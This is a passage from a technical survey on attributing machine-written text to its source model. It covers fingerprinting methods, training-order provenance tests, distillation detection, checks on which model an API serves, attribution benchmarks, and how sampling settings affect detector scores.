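These conditions were favorable because all 2,000 solutions answered the same prompt, which makes repeated strings far more common than in a contractor's code or an account's posts. The collection was also large, at 40,000 tokens even if each solution had only 20, while the candidate comparison made few errors on single texts of 300 tokens. Anubis is therefore most useful when the investigator can't name the alternative source or suspects a mixed collection.

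Token frequencies in a large collection of texts can also help identify the model, and measuring them doesn't require next-token probabilities. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) fitted the token frequencies in six models' output with the formula $f(r)=C/(r+q)^s$, where $r$ is a token's rank by frequency. The fitted $q$ ranged from 1.63 to 3.69 across the models, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.10. They conclude that a few thousand tokens are enough to tell the models apart. But their collections contained 77,000 to 236,000 tokens each, and at 3,000 tokens the standard errors would probably be at least five times as large. All six models also answered the same 100 prompts. In texts collected elsewhere, a difference in topic could change the token frequencies as much as a difference in model.

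### How alike can two models be?

In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues found that models of different sizes in one family often had similar word and grammar habits, and suggested that training data might be the cause. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Suzuki, Ri and Takase tested how much models still differ when they are trained on the same data.

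Each model received the first 50 characters of a web page and generated up to 512 more tokens. Two classifiers were then trained to identify which model wrote a text. One used only token counts, and the other was based on a neural network that reads the text in order. For the public models and the comparison of sizes, the training data was a million texts per model. The table shows how often the classifiers were right.

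| What differed between the models | Chance | Token counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public families, 7 billion parameters each | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Size only (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate only | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay only | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Random seed only | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |
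| Order of the fine-tuning data only | 33.3% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Base model only, before identical fine-tuning | 33.3% | 38.4% | 40.8% |

The random seed sets both a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing the seed alone left a small but detectable difference between models. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training from 100 billion to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in data order or initial weights became harder to distinguish.

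An accuracy of 46% is of little use for one text, but pooling the answers for many texts from the same model makes the identification more reliable. If the errors split evenly between the two wrong models, the right model will be the most common answer 99% of the time after about 130 texts.

An investigator who can read the models' probabilities should do at least as well as these classifiers, because when each source is equally likely, no rule is more accurate than choosing the model that gives the text the highest probability. It is unclear how much better the investigator would do. The earlier estimate for two Pythia models trained from different seeds implied that 33 tokens would be enough for a 1% error rate, but the neural network was wrong more than half the time on texts of up to 512 tokens. Either the network misses most of the evidence or, as already seemed likely, the estimated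 divergence is too high. Scoring the same texts under all three models would help show which explanation is right.

### Testing descent through training order

Two models can produce similar text without one being derived from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Pythia family. EleutherAI trained Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 1.4B-deduped separately, the first on a collection of text and the second on the same collection with duplicates removed. This pair scored 0.80 on a measure of how often two models choose the same tokens, while Pythia 1.4B and one of its fine-tuned versions scored 0.77. An existing test based on this measure would have classified the separately trained pair as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the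 models are unrelated.

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. A model memorizes recent examples slightly better than early ones, and fine-tuning doesn't completely remove this pattern. A separately trained model shouldn't show traces of the same order, even if it was trained on the same data. Developers usually shuffle the data at random, so for an unrelated model, the true order should be statistically no different from any other random order. This allows exact p-values.

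In the query version, the original model's developer takes a random sample of training passages and gets the suspect model's log-likelihood for each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer subtracts the log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model. The developer then computes the rank correlation between these differences and the passages' positions in the training order.

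The correlation is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but thousands of passages can make it unmistakable. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was about $10^{-8}$ or lower in all but six cases. The weakest results came from small models, some of which were badly damaged by fine-tuning. The test also showed that Pythia 2.8B-deduped, a widely used model, was almost certainly mislabelled and had been trained on the data that still contained duplicates, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

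The number of tokens needed is less clear. The main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, but the appendix describes 100,000 passages of 64 tokens (6.4 million tokens) for Pythia and at least a million passages (64 million tokens) for OLMo. The appendix is probably right, because the cost estimate also assumes that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. If a service returns only text, the developer can ask it to continue each passage and check whether it produces the actual next token. With 3 million passages and one attempt at each, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo 7B.

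If the developer has only a text and can't query the model that produced it, it can use one of two other methods. The one that takes less computation counts phrases of up to eight tokens that the text shares with each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches match more often. On output from a Pythia 6.9B checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million. After 43% more training, even 19.2 million tokens gave a median of 0.29. The method therefore needs too much text to work on a single essay or account, though it might help a developer estimate how much of a large platform's text came from its model.

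The other method repeats the last part of the original training run several times, with the data in a different order each time. If the original model wrote the text, it should give the text a higher likelihood than the retrained copies do. In experiments with very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001.

For a more realistic test, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the order of the last 50 billion training tokens. They generated text with one version and used the other two as the retrained copies. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

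These p-values overstate the evidence because they rely on only two copies. If all three versions were equally unrelated to a text, the original would rank first a third of the time by chance. The calculation also treats the spread between the two copies as an exact measure of chance variation. Using a t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in that spread, would raise the medians to roughly 0.15 and 0.12. The developer could get stronger evidence by training more copies, but this is expensive for a large model.

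All versions of the test require the training data in its original order, which developers rarely publish. An outside investigator would therefore usually need the developer's help.

### Students trained on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a harder case than fine-tuning because the student need not share any weights with the teacher. Liu and colleagues note that weight-based fingerprints are typically weak after distillation. The training-order test might still work, since a teacher's outputs depend on its training run. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested it on models that started from the original's weights, not on students trained only on the original's outputs.

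The remaining option is to compare what the two models write, but a resemblance can have several causes. The student may have learned from the teacher's outputs. Both may have learned from the same web pages, including pages where users posted the teacher's answers. Or their developers may have used the same public instruction data and similar tuning methods, which can lead to the same headings, lists and polite phrases.

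Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from a known list of candidates, on tasks such as summarization and question answering. Shared phrases were unreliable, but part-of-speech templates, which are recurring sequences such as determiner, adjective, noun, were more informative because students tended to copy them from their teachers. The true teacher was always on the list, so the result applies only to closed-set identification.

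*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) improves the comparison by using the student's base model, from before distillation, as a reference. If the student resembles the teacher more than the base model did, shared web data in the base model's training can't explain the change, but a tuning method used on both student and teacher still could. The investigator also needs access to the base model, which companies don't always release. A fair test is difficult to build. The researchers write that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another, so they chose most of their teacher and student pairs from different American companies, whose terms restrict distillation.

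An investigator who can query the suspect model can look for features rarer than style. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in the same way and that an unrelated model seldom answers with the same wrong choice. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B did so on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

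On 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false positive rate of 1%. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, so this figure doesn't measure how well the method detects distillation alone. Building the question set requires the original model's next-token scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that nobody should use the result as the only basis for an accusation.

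### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allegedly got access through channels including resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. The advisory also links particular models, alleging for example that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

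The advisory's executive summary and its sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI list companies, source models, periods and capabilities. They don't use text statistics, compare the models' outputs or show the records behind the claims. The advice to American companies covers suspicious accounts, unusual usage and information sharing, not text statistics.

The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. At least one of these dates must be wrong. This may be a drafting error, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details without the underlying records.

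OpenAI and Anthropic had both made similar accusations against Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, earlier that year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory. A ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones.

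Account records would be better evidence of copying than similar style, because they can show who requested the outputs, when, and how many. But they can't by themselves show that a company trained a particular model on those outputs. A careful comparison of the models before and after training could help show that. The published parts of the case described above contain neither kind of evidence in a form outsiders could check.

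The allegations also matter for attributing ordinary texts. If a comparison includes Claude but not a student model trained on Claude's outputs, it may attribute the student's text to Claude.

### Checking which model a service runs

A customer who pays for a particular model may want to check that the service runs it, since the provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model or a compressed version. Checking this is a form of attribution, but the investigator can choose the prompts and send each one as often as necessary.

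Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, showed that very simple prompts can work. The study covered 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Its ten tasks, given in four languages, asked for one-word answers, such as a random number, color or city. Most models answered each prompt 30 times at a temperature of 1. Collecting all the answers cost about $34.

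The answers were far from random, and they differed between models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while the most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3. A model's fingerprint consists of its answer distributions for all 40 combinations of task and language. Bruckner compared fingerprints using the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance TRACE uses. The median was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

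Bruckner assigned each model to the family of the model with the closest fingerprint. This was right for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. Later training can hide a family relationship. For example, one Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

Verifying a claimed identity is easier than finding a model's family. The customer collects a reference fingerprint from a trusted source, such as the model's developer, and rejects the service's claim if the service's fingerprint differs too much from the reference. With all 40 combinations and the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the check rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. This equal error rate was 10.6% with eight combinations and about 120 one-word answers.

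The real error rate would probably be higher. In the true claims, both halves of the answers came from the same collection, whereas a customer would compare answers from two providers. When Bruckner compared across providers, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. The false claims covered every pair of models, most of them from different families. A dishonest provider might instead substitute a smaller or compressed version of the promised model, which would be harder to detect.

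The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its fingerprint was as close to that of an open Qwen model as fingerprints from two halves of the same model's answers typically are to each other. Among 34 pairs of providers supposedly serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner doesn't treat these results as proof of fraud, because updates, permitted compression or caching could also explain a difference.

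By choosing the prompts, the customer can select questions on which models disagree strongly and use the same wording and settings for the service and the reference. Suppose a rival model would answer 42 a third of the time. Each time the service answers 42, the evidence for Qwen3-Max over that rival grows by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats. An essay by one of two similar models that differ by 0.1 nats per token would need about 11 tokens to provide the same amount of evidence. The rival would answer 42 ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts.

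By repeating a prompt, the customer can also measure the service's answer distribution directly. A found essay contains only one sampled token at each position, the investigator usually doesn't know the prompt, and a person may have edited the text.

Bruckner's method requires the model to answer without reasoning first, so the study excluded models whose reasoning users can't switch off. This would also rule out GPT-6 Astra. A customer could still compare the answers such models give after reasoning, but would need new reference fingerprints and error rates.

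## Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar models and topics

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeTeCtive, the text encoder described earlier, named the right model family for 99.5% of texts that resembled its training texts. Its accuracy fell to 63.3% on texts that were of a new kind and came from later versions of the models. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how similar the test texts were to the training texts.

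### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the method identifies the right source. Suppose a test covers ten models with 100 texts each, and two of the models, Large and Mini, are siblings. The table shows invented results.

| True source | Named the right model among the other eight | Named Large | Named Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other eight models (800 texts) | 800 | 0 | 0 |
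| Large (100 texts) | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Mini (100 texts) | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The method correctly identifies 918 of 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 91.8%, but it misidentifies four out of five of Mini's texts. An investigator who relied on it would usually accuse a Mini user of having used Large.

Macro-F1, used earlier for TRACE, averages the F1 scores of the individual sources. If precision $P$ is the share of attributions to a source that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of its texts that the method finds, its F1 score is

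$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Large has a precision of 98/178, or 0.55, and a recall of 0.98, which give an F1 of 0.71. Mini's F1 is 0.33. The macro-F1 over all ten models is still 0.90, so the problem is almost as hard to see from it as from accuracy. Macro-F1 is more useful when some sources have few texts. If the test had only ten texts by Mini and the method still got eight of them wrong, accuracy would rise to 98.9% but macro-F1 only to 0.92.

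Two other measures suit questions about a single suspected model. The first is the AUC used earlier, also called AUROC. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show how many people would be wrongly accused at a particular threshold. The second is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of texts from other sources pass, and reports the share of the suspected model's texts that pass.

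That 1% is an average over whichever other sources the test includes. In the example, it means that nine of the 900 texts not by Large were wrongly attributed to it. If all nine were Mini's, the false positive rate for Mini's texts would be 9%. For a list of candidate models, the full confusion table is the best evidence, because it shows how often each model's texts were attributed to each candidate.

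### The classifier to beat

A method based on next-token probabilities has to compete with classifiers trained to recognize each model's writing. For example, in *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, an older language model from Google, to read a text and predict its source as the next token.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a stronger example in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 answers from each. On new answers, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Even a logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time.

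Some of this accuracy comes from chatbots' characteristic opening phrases and formatting. ChatGPT often opened with "certainly", and Claude with phrases such as "based on the text". The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists, a classifier still reached 73.1%. Anyone who passes off a chatbot's answer as their own is likely to delete the opening phrase and much of the formatting, so identifying the model is easier in a test on raw answers than in practice.

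These habits don't explain most of the result, though. In a similar test with four open models, asking for plain text without formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. Longer texts raised accuracy, but the gain levelled off at around 256 tokens.

The classifiers also remained accurate on new prompts. Sun and colleagues trained them on answers to one of four collections of prompts and tested them on answers to the others, and accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%. This suggests that the classifiers can handle unfamiliar topics, but the four open models were the same throughout and every text was an answer to a prompt in one of these collections. Giving every model the same prompts is good practice, because otherwise a classifier can identify a model by the subject matter of its texts. But the results don't show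 how accurate the classifiers would be on text produced in another way, for instance by writing a long set of instructions and asking for several drafts.

Models from the same family were much harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With only the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, it was right 63.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

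All these tests were closed-set, meaning the true source was always one of the models the classifier was trained to recognize. They couldn't measure errors on text from other models. To test this case, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier with Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, in place of Grok. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

### From TuringBench to OpenTuringBench

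*TuringBench* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large benchmarks for attribution. It had 200,000 texts and 20 possible sources: human writers and 19 generators from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Several generators were versions of GPT-2, so even this early benchmark required telling closely related models apart. But it did not test attribution on new topics or unseen models.

*OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) added both. Seven open models wrote news articles for about 41,000 HuffPost headlines, and detectors had to attribute each text to one of the seven models or to human journalists. The best text classifiers had an F1 of 0.997, averaged across sources and weighted by the number of texts from each. Of six simple statistics based on GPT-2's next-token predictions, the best was GLTR's token ranks, which scored only 0.343.

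When the models wrote essays instead of news, the best classifier's F1 fell to 0.51, evidently because much of what it had learned was specific to news articles. The probability statistics' scores could not fall as far because they started so low, but the best was still lower than the classifier's, at 0.28.

The benchmark's test on an unseen model measures how well a method separates machine text from human writing. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the method can recognize that a text came from an unfamiliar model. The texts came from Yi-1.5 9B or from people, and there were only two classes, with no "none of these" answer. Average token rank had the highest F1, 0.755, but scored only 0.190 when used to tell the seven models apart. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that it did well on the unseen model because it seldom misclassified machine text as human.

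### GhostWriteBench: new genres and unseen models

Shetty and colleagues released GhostWriteBench, which includes a proper open-set test, in March 2026. It contains 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, by ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote an outline, then the book one segment at a time, using a running summary to keep the story consistent. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from each end of every book, where a title or an author's name might reveal the source.

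One test uses genres that were missing from a model's training books. Another leaves out each of the ten models in turn and tests the method on that model's books, where the correct answer is to name no model. Each method therefore names a model only if its confidence reaches a threshold. This threshold is the same in every test because, in practice, an investigator doesn't know whether a text comes from a familiar source.

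The table shows macro-F1 scores. N-GRAM is a traditional classifier that combines character sequences, part-of-speech sequences and summary statistics. TRACE, described earlier, maps changes in GPT-2's token ranks or entropies. Its entropy maps appear twice, once for each way of comparing them.

| Method | Training books per model | Familiar genres | New genres | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
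| N-GRAM | 10–35 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DeTeCtive | 10–35 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, rank | 10–35 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| TRACE, entropy (Jensen–Shannon) | 10–35 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, entropy (norm-mean) | 10–35 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Average rank | 10–35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| N-GRAM | 3–5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| DeTeCtive | 3–5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| TRACE, rank | 3–5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
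| TRACE, entropy (Jensen–Shannon) | 3–5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, entropy (norm-mean) | 3–5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average rank | 3–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

With plenty of training books, the probability patterns were no better than N-GRAM at recognizing known models. The best version of TRACE matched N-GRAM on familiar genres but scored lower on new ones, 0.82 versus N-GRAM's 0.92. The familiar-genre scores may be somewhat inflated for every method, because each model had its own list of training genres and a classifier could get some answers right by recognizing the genre. But N-GRAM can't have depended much on this, since its score fell by only 0.04 on new genres.

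TRACE's advantage on known models appears when training books are scarce. With three to five books per model, it scored 0.67 on familiar genres and 0.49 on new ones, while the other methods scored at most 0.53 and 0.27. Part of this lead comes from the thresholds. Without them, the neural classifier TopFormer scored 0.69 on familiar genres, slightly ahead of TRACE, but TRACE still led clearly on new genres, 0.56 to 0.31.

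### Is TRACE better at rejecting unseen models?

On unseen models, TRACE's best score was 0.58 and N-GRAM's was 0.28. These scores depend heavily on the threshold, so the gap may overstate TRACE's advantage. A method that never named a model would be right about every unseen model but useless for identifying known ones. With few training books, the average-rank statistic comes close to this. It scored 0.00 on known models and 0.40 on unseen ones, and the latter score is better than N-GRAM's.

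N-GRAM's 0.28 is the mean of three random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Since scores can't be negative, a spread this wide means that one split scored about 0.7 or 0.8 and the other two scored below 0.2. The thresholds were 0.40, 0.75 and 0.40, so the high score probably came from the split with the 0.75 threshold. Shetty and colleagues chose the thresholds using only two extra books per model, which is very little data for deciding how much confidence to require, and none of those books were in an unfamiliar genre.

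Another test, which needs no thresholds, measured how well each method's confidence separated books by known models from books by unseen ones in an even mix. TRACE's entropy versions had an AUROC of 0.92, and N-GRAM had 0.90. DeTeCtive, which had come second on unseen models with ample training data, had 0.81. N-GRAM's confidence therefore distinguishes unfamiliar authors nearly as well as TRACE's does, and most of the gap between 0.58 and 0.28 comes from where the thresholds were set. TRACE may still be the safer choice for someone with too few books to set a threshold well.

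Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Over all the splits, the Jensen–Shannon version of TRACE averaged 0.54 on unseen models. It scored 0.99 when the unseen model was DeepSeek and 0.98 when it was Claude Sonnet, but 0.22 and 0.17 for the two Qwen models. For someone who has to rule out Qwen, the last two figures are more useful than the average.

The Qwen models belong to one family, the two GPT models to another, and the two Gemini models to a third. Shetty and colleagues found that N-GRAM and DeTeCtive tended to confuse models from the same family. They also rescored the unseen-model test so that naming a model from the same family counted as correct. With few training books, the score of a fine-tuned BERT classifier went from 0.04 to 0.55, and that of the rank version of TRACE from 0.18 to 0.53. With more training books, BERT's score fell from 0.29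 to 0.09, so classifiers don't choose models from the same family consistently enough to identify an unseen model's family.

### Ten human authors

Both entropy versions of TRACE scored 1.00 at rejecting books written by people, compared with 0.48 for N-GRAM and 0.16 for DeTeCtive. This is TRACE's most impressive result, but the test used only ten human authors. If each contributed one book, the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate extends down to 69%.

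The human books came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly offers works old enough to be out of copyright. The models' examples included excerpts from such books, but a novel from 1890 may still differ from a generated one in ways that a novel from 2026 would not, so a test using books by living authors would be more convincing.

It also covers only whole books. TRACE needs at least 10,000 tokens, so none of its scores apply to an essay or a news article.

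### The same test in six languages

*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to 928 books in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, generated by five models and averaging about 59,000 words. Its results weaken the case for using TRACE to reject unseen models. With 10 to 30 training books per model, N-GRAM was the best method on unseen models in five of the six languages and came second in Russian. No method was best in every combination of language and test, and versions of TRACE came first in some. TRACE used Gemma to score the texts, whereas in the earlier experiment it used GPT-2.

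Greco and colleagues also trained each method on books in one language and tested it on another. The scores of TRACE and N-GRAM fell to nearly zero in most cases. Changing the language shifts all of TRACE's maps, so the map of an Italian book by Gemini no longer resembles the map of a Spanish one. Using TRACE on a Spanish text therefore requires Spanish reference books.

XLM-RoBERTa, a neural text encoder trained on many languages, did much better. After training on Italian books, it scored 0.981 on Spanish ones. Surprisingly, it scored only 0.676 on Italian books in new genres, so changing the genre lowered its score more than switching to a closely related language. It scored lowest on Chinese, averaging 0.582 across the five other training languages. The encoder must have learned something about the models that still holds when the vocabulary changes, although Greco and colleagues don't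 identify it.

### Teaching an open model to imitate each candidate

The comparisons so far suggest that next-token probabilities from a general-purpose surrogate are a weak basis for attribution. Ko and colleagues obtained much better results by adapting the surrogate to each candidate. Their method, ATLAS, starts with one open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and trains a separate small set of extra weights on each model family's texts. One version of Qwen then predicts text as if GPT had written it, another as if Claude had, and so on. ATLAS scores the disputed text under every version and picks the family with the best score. Because these trained imitations replace the closed models in the candidate comparison, ATLAS requires only sample texts from each family.

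ATLAS limits the influence of any single token, much like the capped scores described earlier. When it compares two families, it divides each family's probability for a token by the other's and caps the ratio at one. If the Claude version gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the GPT version gives it 0.1, Claude gets 1 for that token and GPT gets 0.5. If the Claude version's probability were a thousand times the GPT version's, GPT would get 0.001 and Claude would still get 1. ATLAS averages these results over the text. In one comparison, capping raised accuracy on later model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

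To test it, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, MAABench, with texts of 90 to 220 words from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. The methods trained on news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews written by the oldest of four versions of each model. The harder tests used the three later versions, new kinds of text (patents and Stack Exchange posts), or both. For the new kinds of text, the model also had a different system prompt, which gave it a persona. The table shows each method's accuracy. Guessing would give 20%.

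| Method | Familiar texts | New kinds of text | Later versions | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 45.6% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| DeTeCtive | 99.5% | 94.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

The top three methods are almost perfect on familiar texts, so those texts can't be used to rank them. The text classifiers' accuracy falls by about five percentage points on a new kind of text and by nearly thirty on a new model version. New versions are the greater worry for an investigator, because providers release them every few months and a classifier may soon be out of date. ATLAS's accuracy falls by about 15 points on new versions, roughly half as much.

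Sniffer and Binoculars, which use surrogate models without further training, are much less accurate than ATLAS. The gap comes from ATLAS's training on the candidates' own texts, since none of the three methods has access to the candidates' probabilities. When trained on 1,000 texts per family instead of about 30,000, ATLAS still correctly attributed 80.1% of the texts by later versions, more than any text classifier trained on the full set.

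ATLAS reached 95.7% accuracy on the out-of-distribution texts in OpenTuringBench, while the best of the nine other methods that Ko and colleagues tested reached 62.2%. With this kind of adaptation, probability methods match text classifiers on familiar texts and outperform them on unfamiliar ones.

These results apply only to a closed set of families. ATLAS names a family and not a specific model, so the scores don't measure whether it can distinguish models within a family. Ko and colleagues leave families outside the set to future work, but another of their experiments suggests how ATLAS might misattribute their texts. They trained ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it texts by other developers' models to see which family each one resembled. It assigned 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 90.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's to GPT. Grok 4.7's texts went mostly to GPT, as Grok-2's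 had in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

In this experiment, ATLAS could reject a text if none of the three adapted versions predicted it better than the original Qwen did. It correctly rejected 68.2% of texts by Falcon3 7B and 74.6% by Granite 3.0 8B, both older open models, but at most 0.4% of texts by any of seven recent models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

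## How generation settings, missing prompts and editing change the scores

An investigator who has the exact weights of the right model can still score a text with the wrong probabilities. Both tests assume that the investigator evaluates each token under the distribution that produced it. A changed temperature, an unknown prompt or a later edit breaks this assumption. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024) suggest in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* that anything that stops a detector from reproducing the probabilities used to generate a text can make the detector less accurate.

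The mismatch between the two distributions raises the score, as it does for text from another generator, but a less random generator lowers it, so the net effect depends on the conditions.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

A temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales them to add up to one. If $p=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $T=0.5$, the probabilities become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The evaluator's log-perplexity on the resulting text tends to

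$$0.658\times0.69+0.237\times1.20+0.105\times1.61=0.91$$

The evaluator's entropy is 1.03, so a two-sided test with a tolerance of 0.1 would reject the model's own writing if the text were long enough. A top_p limit of 0.8 has a similar effect because it removes the third token and lowers the score to 0.88. A temperature of 1.5 raises the score to 1.08.

The one-sided version of the one-model test accepts any score below the benchmark, so it works with low temperatures and top_p limits but not with high temperatures. It also accepts more text from other sources. For example, at a temperature near zero, any model whose most likely token is the first one produces only that token, so its text scores 0.69 and passes. The most likely next word is often the same across real models, so such false positives are realistic.

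Temperature can also make the candidate comparison pick the wrong model. Suppose a rival model has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). On the text generated at a temperature of 0.5, the rival scores 0.86 and the true generator 0.91, so the comparison picks the rival. An investigator with white-box access can rescore the text at several temperatures using the same logits. At a temperature of 0.5, the true generator scores 0.854, just below the rival's 0.858. By the earlier rough estimate, reliably detecting a gap this small takes about 2,300 tokens, and more if the rival's temperature is also unknown.

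Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) measured these effects in human-versus-machine detection in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They gave Llama 3.2 3B the prompts for 2,000 human texts and generated a version of each text under 37 settings. Their two detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker relative of DetectGPT), used Llama 3.2 3B itself and its instruction-tuned version, so the detectors had the generator's weights. Perplexity in the table is $e$ raised to the log-perplexity.

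| Source or setting | Average perplexity | AUC, Binoculars | AUC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 14.3 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Top_p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.016 | 0.477 |

A few extreme texts probably dominate the average perplexities, since one setting outside the table averages 307 while its two neighbors average 6 and 20. The AUCs are more informative. An AUC near zero means Binoculars still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but machine text now scores above human text. Dubois and colleagues suggest a second threshold for unusually high scores. This would not help Fast-DetectGPT under a repetition penalty, because the human and machine scores overlap there.

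They also tried replacing the main scoring model with an equal mixture of all 37 settings. This raised Binoculars' AUC only from 0.945 to 0.957 at a temperature of 0.9 and from 0.020 to 0.034 at 1.1. One weakness is that they mixed the distributions separately at every token, which can add up to $\ln 37$, or 3.6 nats, to each token's score compared with knowing the right setting. An investigator could instead compute the whole text's probability under each setting and average the 37 results, which would add at most 3.6 nats to the score of the entire text.

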